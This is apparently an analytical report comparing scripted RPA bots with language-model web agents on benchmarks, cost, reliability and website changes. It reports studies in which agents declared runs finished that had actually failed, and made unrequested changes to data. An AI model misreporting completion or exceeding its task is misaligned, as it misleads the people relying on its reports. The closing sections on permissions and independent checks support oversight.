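In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two small versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, to operate web pages from screenshots with numbered boxes around the elements. The two agents completed 53.3 and 55.5 per cent of attempts at the full collection of 119 tasks. These rates are well below CC-Net's average, but the agents trained on only 9,200 steps from MiniWoB++ and could take at most ten steps per attempt.

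Language-model agents usually write out an action such as "click(6)" piece by piece. Gan and colleagues added small networks that directly choose the type of action and the box to act on, much as CC-Net does. The language model takes over when the networks' confidence is low. On MiniWoB++, this made the smaller agent 1.39 times as fast but lowered its success rate by 0.8 percentage points. The researchers had also used MiniWoB++ early in the project to set the confidence threshold.

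Researchers now use MiniWoB++ in large part for experiments like these. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which describes software for running six benchmarks in the same way, explains why more realistic tests are slower. WebArena, one of the six, consists of working copies of shops, forums and other sites. An agent's changes to a site can spoil the next task, so researchers can run only two to four tasks at once and have to restore the sites between agents. When tasks are independent, a laptop can run up to 20 at once.

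Researchers also use the small pages as one environment among many. In *LifeMem*, for example, they supply only 48 of the 1,230 test cases.

### Does a high score predict success on real sites?

Some of the skills do carry over. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to find elements in screenshots from a description. This training raised its score on 35 MiniWoB tasks from 48.4 to 67.0 per cent, and also improved its results on phone apps and on recorded pages from real websites. An agent that cannot find the right button on a page with ten elements is unlikely to find it on a page with a thousand. Shaw and colleagues likewise found it useful to train Pix2Act on MiniWoB++ before WebShop.

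Practice in a simulation can also prepare an agent for live sites. WebShop's agents did about as well on amazon.com and ebay.com as in the simulated shop. But the shop closely resembled those sites, and a program converted the live pages into the same simple text the agents had trained on. MiniWoB++ pages resemble real ones much less. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, the raw HTML of a real page can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

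The results from Gan and colleagues are the most direct evidence that a high score on MiniWoB++ does not carry over to other tests, because they tested the same kind of agent on both MiniWoB++ and WebArena. The two agents that completed over half of their MiniWoB++ attempts completed only 12.5 and 13.6 per cent of 174 WebArena tasks, despite extra training on WebArena. Even these scores overstate how well the agents handled new work. The smaller agent succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time on tasks that followed the same pattern as one in training, such as adding a different product to a wish list, but only 4.2 per cent of the time on other tasks.

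MiniWoB++ scores can also hide an agent's inability to compose text. In one experiment, the small networks made every decision and could enter only texts from a list. This agent still scored 45 per cent on MiniWoB++, compared with 53 to 55 per cent when the language model could write. On WebArena it scored 3 to 4 per cent, about a third of what the language model achieved. MiniWoB++ pages usually supply the text an agent needs, while a realistic task may require it to compose a search or an answer.

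Small changes in MiniWoB++ scores are no more reliable a guide to performance on realistic sites. Letting the small networks handle the easier decisions slightly lowered both agents' scores on MiniWoB++ and slightly raised them on WebArena. The gain was only one or two WebArena tasks, so it may be chance, but a researcher who looked only at MiniWoB++ would have rejected the change. *WorkArena* (2024), a benchmark of tasks in business software, also found much wider gaps between language models on realistic sites than on MiniWoB, so two models with similar MiniWoB scores may differ greatly on business software.

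Stronger agents have since made rapid progress on the realistic sites. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) says the best reported WebArena score rose from about 14 per cent to 61.7 per cent in about eighteen months. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives 73.9 per cent for its best model on the 812 tasks of WebArena-Verified. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, the best agents completed 62.3 per cent of tasks. These scores are a better guide to how agents would do at office work than a MiniWoB++ average, but they also depend on the choice of tasks. The leading agent on *WebArena-Pro*'s communication tasks, for example, completed 81.8 per cent of them, almost 20 points above its own average.

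## Scripted bots against language-model agents on the same tasks

Benchmarks such as WebArena compare agents with one another and with people, but not with the scripted bots that already do such work in offices. A firm choosing between a bot and an agent needs to know how often each completes the same task, how long it takes, and what it costs to build and run. Two small experiments measured most of this. The bot was faster and made fewer mistakes in both, but the agent took far less time to set up in one of them.

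In 2024, language models were still a long way from competing with scripted bots. Wornow and colleagues, who also interviewed the hospital and the invoicing company, tested GPT-4 on 30 WebArena tasks in software for managing code and online shops. It completed 17 per cent of them from a short description and 40 per cent with step-by-step instructions. With the instructions, it chose the right next action 92 per cent of the time, up from 83 per cent without them. Since the tasks averaged 8.7 steps, at these rates GPT-4 would complete about 48 and 20 per cent of them (0.92⁸·⁷ and 0.83⁸·⁷). The actual results were a little lower, partly because it sometimes chose the right action but the wrong element on the page. The paper also presents the 40 per cent as an improvement from zero, but zero was the score of an earlier GPT-4 agent, and the researchers had picked tasks which that agent had failed.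 They did not run a scripted bot on the tasks.

### Three exercises with UiPath and Claude

Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared UiPath with a computer-use agent from the AI company Anthropic, running on its model Claude Sonnet 4. They took three exercises from a website where RPA developers practise:

- Copy employees' details from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields change places in every round.
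- Watch a fictional share price and tell the user when it falls below $70.
- Read a table of four invoices, open the picture of each one, and write its number, date, company and total to a file. The invoices come in two layouts, and their order changes whenever the page reloads.

| | Shifting form | Share price | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath, successful runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
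| Agent, successful runs | 0 of 1 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| UiPath, average time | 140 s | 54 s | 20 s |
| Agent, average time | no result | 110 s | 203 s |
| UiPath, building time | 40 min | 38 min | 240 min |
| Agent, building time | no result | 10 min | 15 min |

UiPath did better than the agent on the shifting form, even though the task seems suited to an agent. The agent found the right fields wherever they moved, but its software, a public test version, froze after several actions. When the session was restarted, the agent lost track of the work, so the researchers gave up after one run. UiPath completed the form every time after the developer had spent about 15 minutes correcting selectors. A selector based on a field's label can cope with this kind of change.

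On the invoice task, the agent read the tables and pictures accurately, but it sometimes opened an office program it did not need, and those runs usually failed. The researchers had already limited the task to the first page of the table because the agent had trouble keeping track of a longer one.

Ten runs each are too few to be sure that UiPath was more reliable. The agent failed four of its invoice runs and UiPath failed none. If four failures were spread at random across the 20 runs, the same program would have had all four about 8.7 per cent of the time (420 of the 4,845 possible combinations), which is above the usual limit of 5 per cent. With 20 runs each and the same success rates, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. The difference in speed was clear even in this small sample.

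The building times need more caution because the researchers measured them only up to the first successful run. A script that works once will normally work again on the same page. But in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found that an agent that succeeds at a desktop task once may fail the next time, even with the same model and instructions. They attribute this partly to unclear instructions and partly to the agent choosing a different approach on each run. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten, as on the share-price task, would complete 20 daily runs without a failure only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The agent automation that took 15 minutes to build failed four times in ten, while the UiPath automation that took 240 minutes worked in every run.

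One developer built each script once, and the 240 minutes seem to include an hour spent learning UiPath's text recognition and another correcting a formatting mistake. The paper is inconsistent about whether its totals exclude time spent on such errors. An experienced developer might have needed half the time, which would still be eight times as long as it took to write the agent's prompt.

### Fetching reports from a laboratory's website

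*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* describes a test of a scripted bot and a language-model agent on work that a breast specialist in Brazil had been doing by hand: signing in to a laboratory's website and downloading her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports. The researchers built the bot with Playwright, a programming library that controls a browser. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model from Google. Each program processed the same 69 patients twice, one week apart.

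Choosing which documents to download was difficult because the website listed the reports alongside letters for planning operations with similar titles, and some entries had no useful title. Over the two rounds, the programs should have downloaded 142 documents and skipped the other 314.

| | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports downloaded | 142 of 142 | 137 of 142 |
| Wrong or duplicate downloads | 5 | 11 |
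| F1 score | 98.3% | 94.5% |
| Average time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct downloads / (2 × correct downloads + wrong downloads + missed reports)

For the agent, this is 274 / (274 + 11 + 5), or 94.5 per cent. At the speeds in the table, the bot would process all 69 patients in under 20 minutes, while the agent would need about four hours. The researchers also had a daily quota of model calls, so they had to spread the patients over five days.

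All five of the agent's missed reports came in the first round. Its recall, the share of the correct reports that it downloaded, was 93 per cent that week and 100 per cent the next, with the same patients on the same website. The researchers could not explain the change, but they found the cause of the bot's five wrong downloads, which were also silent failures. A web page can contain several frames, each with its own document, and the bot sometimes took the wrong frame or one that was still loading. The researchers corrected the rule for choosing a frame, and the fault did not return in later tests.

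The agent's wrong downloads are harder to explain. The researchers suggest that the model misjudged what some reports contained, but the agent checked each report's text with the same fixed code as the bot. The agent also missed five reports, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the two programs were equally reliable because both collected every expected report for every registered patient.

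The experiment covered one website, two rounds and one small model. A stronger model might have made fewer mistakes, probably at a higher price. The website's layout did not change between the rounds, so the experiment did not test the agent's supposed advantage when layouts change.

### How many reports pay for a script

An agent can cost less to build than a scripted bot but more to run, so which is cheaper overall can depend on the number of cases. Neither experiment gives all the figures needed for the calculation, so this illustration combines building times from the invoice exercise with running costs from the medical reports, although the tasks were quite different.

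The agent saved 240 − 15 = 225 minutes of building, worth $225 if a developer costs $60 an hour. It then cost $0.187 − $0.030 = $0.157 more for each report. The bot catches up after

225 / 0.157 ≈ 1,430 reports.

A clinic that fetches 71 reports a month would take 20 months to reach that number, while a hospital that fetches 1,000 a week would take ten days. Průcha and colleagues similarly suggest using agents for small automations that run infrequently. In many offices, such jobs run too rarely to justify a bot, so people still do them by hand, and agents could take them over.

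Small changes to the assumptions move the result a long way.

| Change to the assumptions | The bot catches up after |
|---|---|
| None | 1,430 reports |
| An experienced developer needs only 120 minutes | 670 reports |
| A clerk on $30 an hour spends five minutes correcting each of the agent's extra errors | 640 reports |
| A redesign costs the bot an hour's repair every three months, and the agent carries on without help | Never, below about 380 reports a quarter |

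The agent made 11 more errors than the bot over 142 reports. Correcting them at $2.50 each adds about $0.19 per report, which is more than the agent's extra running cost. This figure excludes the clerk's work in finding the errors.

In the invoice exercise, the agent cost about $0.28 per run of four invoices. If the bot cost nothing to run, $225 would pay for about 800 agent runs, or 3,200 invoices. But at the experiment's failure rate, four in ten of those runs would fail, and somebody would have to notice and repeat them. The experiments used a free edition of UiPath for the invoices and a free library for the medical reports. A commercial RPA licence would raise the number of cases a bot needs to break even.

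### Changing the website

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that an agent keeps working when the website changes. Several research groups have tested agents on altered pages, but none ran a scripted bot on the same pages.

For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web, with the same content and tasks in every design. People completed about 97 per cent of the tasks whatever the design. When a small open model worked from screenshots with numbered elements, its success rate ranged from 2.6 per cent on the oldest design to 21.4 per cent on the fourth. When the same model read the page's HTML instead, its success rate stayed between 20 and 28 per cent across the designs. Ishmam and Marino think this is because a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its underlying code.

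They also trained an agent on one website design and tested it on later ones, which the recorded websites in World of Bits did not allow. Training a small text model on the oldest design alone raised its score on that design only from 22.0 to 23.0 per cent, and cut its score on the fifth design from 18.8 to 9.7 per cent. An agent that learns one company's website from demonstrations can therefore become almost as dependent on its layout as a script is. When trained on five designs instead, the model scored 29.7 per cent on a sixth that it had never seen.

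These were small models, and even their best scores were too low for office work. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested six stronger agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each agent attempted 519 tasks on a normal website and again on an altered one. The alterations included hidden buttons, labels beside the wrong fields, temporary server errors, decoy records and false messages that a change had been saved. The researchers allowed only alterations that a competent user could notice and work around.

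The agents' success rates fell by 22.9 percentage points on average. People tried 140 of the tasks, and their success rates fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 when they repeated the same task. On average, agents also failed about half of the altered tasks whose normal version they had solved. This failure rate probably exaggerates the effect of the changes, because an agent can fail a repeated task even when nothing has changed. The 22.9-point fall isn't exaggerated in this way, since chance failures affect both versions.

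Only a minority of the alterations resembled redesigns, and these did less damage than the others. Agents' success rates fell by 3 to 14 points when they had to find another way to act, for example because the usual button was hidden, and by 25 to 39 points when they had to check whether an action had worked. Agents already struggled with the hidden-control tasks on the normal websites, so their success rates had less room to fall. Still, the results suggest that a moved button is a smaller danger to a good agent than a page that wrongly reports success. The same false message would mislead a script that only looks for the word "Saved", but not one that reopens the record and reads the new value.

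Two other tests could isolate the effect of a redesign more precisely. *StressWeb* (2026) repeats each task with changes to what the agent sees, to what its actions mean or to whether they take effect. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, replace a single control and leave the rest of the task alone. In one of their train bookings, the agent picks the date from a pop-up calendar. In another version, it has to type the date in the format that the field expects. For each type of control, the researchers define the effect of the change as

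Δ = success rate on the original tasks − success rate on the altered tasks.

This would also be a good test for a bot, because the bot's selector for the calendar may match nothing in the new version. But the published scores combine the original and altered tasks, so they do not give Δ even for agents. How much an agent would save a firm after a redesign is still unknown.

### Finished, partly finished and declared finished

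Agents improved quickly after Wornow and colleagues tested GPT-4. The best of the six agents that Yin and colleagues tested completed 72 per cent of the tasks on the normal websites. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write that computer-use agents have surpassed people in some cases. Such results depend on how a benchmark scores partly completed tasks. In the tests by Emelyanov and colleagues, a train booking must meet seven conditions. An agent that gets only the fare wrong meets six of them and would score 86 per cent with partial credit, but the researchers give it zero.

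Yin and colleagues calculated their results both ways. When a run needed only half of the available credit to pass, the altered websites lowered success rates by 16.6 points instead of 22.9. Some failed runs had therefore completed much of the task. In an office, a half-finished task can be worse than an unstarted one. If an agent has marked four of five invoices as paid, somebody has to work out which one is left, whereas a bot's work queue can show its status.

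An agent's own report is a poor substitute for that record. One set-up tested by Emelyanov and colleagues declared all 152 tasks finished but had completed 59 per cent of them, leaving about 62 silent failures. Four of the six agents tested by Yin and colleagues declared nearly every run on the altered websites finished. Across all six, between 54 and 85 per cent of the runs declared finished had failed. The altered websites were meant to be difficult, so an ordinary office should expect a lower rate, but a work queue that relied on such reports would mark all of these failures as complete.

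In about one in six altered runs, the website displayed a success message without saving anything, and the agents failed 70 per cent of these runs. In one, an agent submitted a return to an online shop, received a false confirmation and stopped after five steps without checking the order. It had completed the same task on the normal website. Yin and colleagues recommend that agents reread the record before they stop, just as a careful programmer makes a bot do before it repeats a payment.

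Newer agents were not necessarily faster either. One agent that Emelyanov and colleagues tested with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model, averaged 221 seconds and about 12 cents per task. The agent that fetched medical reports took 207 seconds per patient with an older model. The tasks differ, so these times don't show whether agents became faster, but both are much longer than the bot's 16 seconds.

### Agents that write the script

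A firm can combine the agent's short building time with the bot's low running cost by having an agent do the task a few times and turning its actions into a script. *AutoRPA* does this in several steps. The agent first works through an example, and its actions refer to particular elements, such as "click element 2". These numbers may be wrong on the next screen. A second model therefore replaces each number with a description of the element, much like a selector. For an invoice form, the result could look like this:

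```
field = find_element(text="Invoice no.", editable=True)
assert field != -1, "Cannot find invoice field"
input_text(field, invoice_number)
```

The first line looks for a field that accepts typing and has the right text. The second stops the script if there is no such field, and the third types the number. Another model then joins these pieces into one program and adds the conditions and loops that different cases need. If the program fails on a test case, the agent takes over where it stopped and completes the task. The model then uses the agent's actions to improve the script.

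The researchers tested the method on 116 kinds of task in Android phone apps, with one new example of each. The table gives the results with GPT-5. The number of tokens largely determines what a model costs to use.

| | Success rate | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74.1% | 142,500 | 8.6 min |
| Generated script alone | 70.7% | 6,200 | 2.7 min |
| Script, with the agent for tasks that resisted scripting | 75.9% | 30,600 | 4.4 min |

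The scripts completed 82 of the 116 tasks with about 4 per cent of the tokens used by the agent, which completed 86. The combination completed 88, too small a lead over the agent to mean much. The scripts probably did nearly as well as the agent because it could retry failed examples while the system was building them, so they drew on its successes. When the older model GPT-4.1 had to write scripts without first watching an agent explore the task, the combined system's success rate fell from 51.7 to 32.5 per cent.

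The method needs several examples of each task and an automatic way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A benchmark supplies both, but an invoicing department would have to prepare them. Like CC-Net, the method also depends on the underlying list of screen elements. The apps did not change between building the scripts and testing them, so the results do not show how often the scripts would need repair in use.

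UiPath's Healing Agent calls an agent only when a script detects a failure. This keeps running costs low as long as failures are rare, but it doesn't help with failures the script doesn't detect.

A third way is to give an agent fixed code for the steps where a mistake would be serious. The medical agent found the patient and opened each report itself, but a fixed program checked the text, saved the file and looked for duplicates. The prompt told the agent not to extract reports on its own, because the general extraction function was slow and used many tokens. At the end, the agent had to return its results in a set format, which another program checked. The experiment therefore compared the scripted bot with an agent that already left much of the work to scripts. An agent without this help would probably have cost more and made more mistakes.

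To process an invoice, an agent could read the supplier's email and suggest the invoice number and amount. Fixed code could then compare them with the purchase order, reject any invoice the firm has already paid, and enter the other invoices. The agent's mistakes would still matter, but most would become exceptions for a person to handle.

### What limits an agent's actions

A scripted bot can do a great deal of harm, but only by following instructions that somebody wrote. A reviewer who reads every branch of a payment bot's script can confirm that it never opens the page for suppliers' bank details. Reading an agent's prompt does not give the same assurance, because the prompt describes the result the user wants and the model chooses each click during the run. A prompt can also prohibit actions, as the medical agent's did with instructions never to return to the sign-in page or search for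 the same patient twice, but this only makes those actions less likely.

Yin and colleagues measured how often agents changed something they should have left alone. Their checking program listed the changes each task required and the data that had to stay the same. An agent that marked five invoice emails as read, as instructed, and then marked an unrelated message failed the task. In about 18 per cent of the classified failures among agents that read the page as text, the agent made all the required changes but also an unwanted one. For the most successful agent, the share was 26 per cent of 288 failures, or about one in seven of all its runs on the altered websites. Some of those websites contained decoys and fraudulent emails meant to mislead the agent, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

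More capable agents will not necessarily make fewer unwanted changes after completing a task. Agents that worked only from screenshots rarely completed a task, which is the main reason they almost never made such changes.

The choice of account therefore matters even more for an agent than for a bot. If the account can edit bank details, only the agent's judgement prevents it from doing so. Both programs in the medical experiment signed in with the doctor's user name and password. She had agreed to this, but the laboratory could not tell her actions from theirs in its records. The agent also received the password in its prompt, which is less safe than keeping it in a vault because the prompt goes to a language model. A safer design would give the agent its own account, limited to reading reports, and let fixed code sign in.

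Permissions cannot prevent every mistake, since an agent allowed to create payments can create a wrong one. Wornow and colleagues suggest a list of sensitive actions that automatically hand control to a person. The list could include releasing a payment, but it has to be short, because an employee who has to approve every click would do better to enter the invoice herself.

A check on an agent's finished work needs an independent source of information, as a supervisory bot does. Emelyanov and colleagues use the events that the website recorded, not the agent's report, to decide whether a booking succeeded. Such checks are more urgent for agents than for scripted bots because agents' mistakes are less predictable.

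Mistakes are also harder to investigate with an agent. If a bot pays an invoice twice, a developer can run the script on a test copy with the same invoice and the same frozen screen, and the error should occur again. An agent may handle the invoice correctly the second time, so the organisation has to keep the screens the agent received and every action it took.
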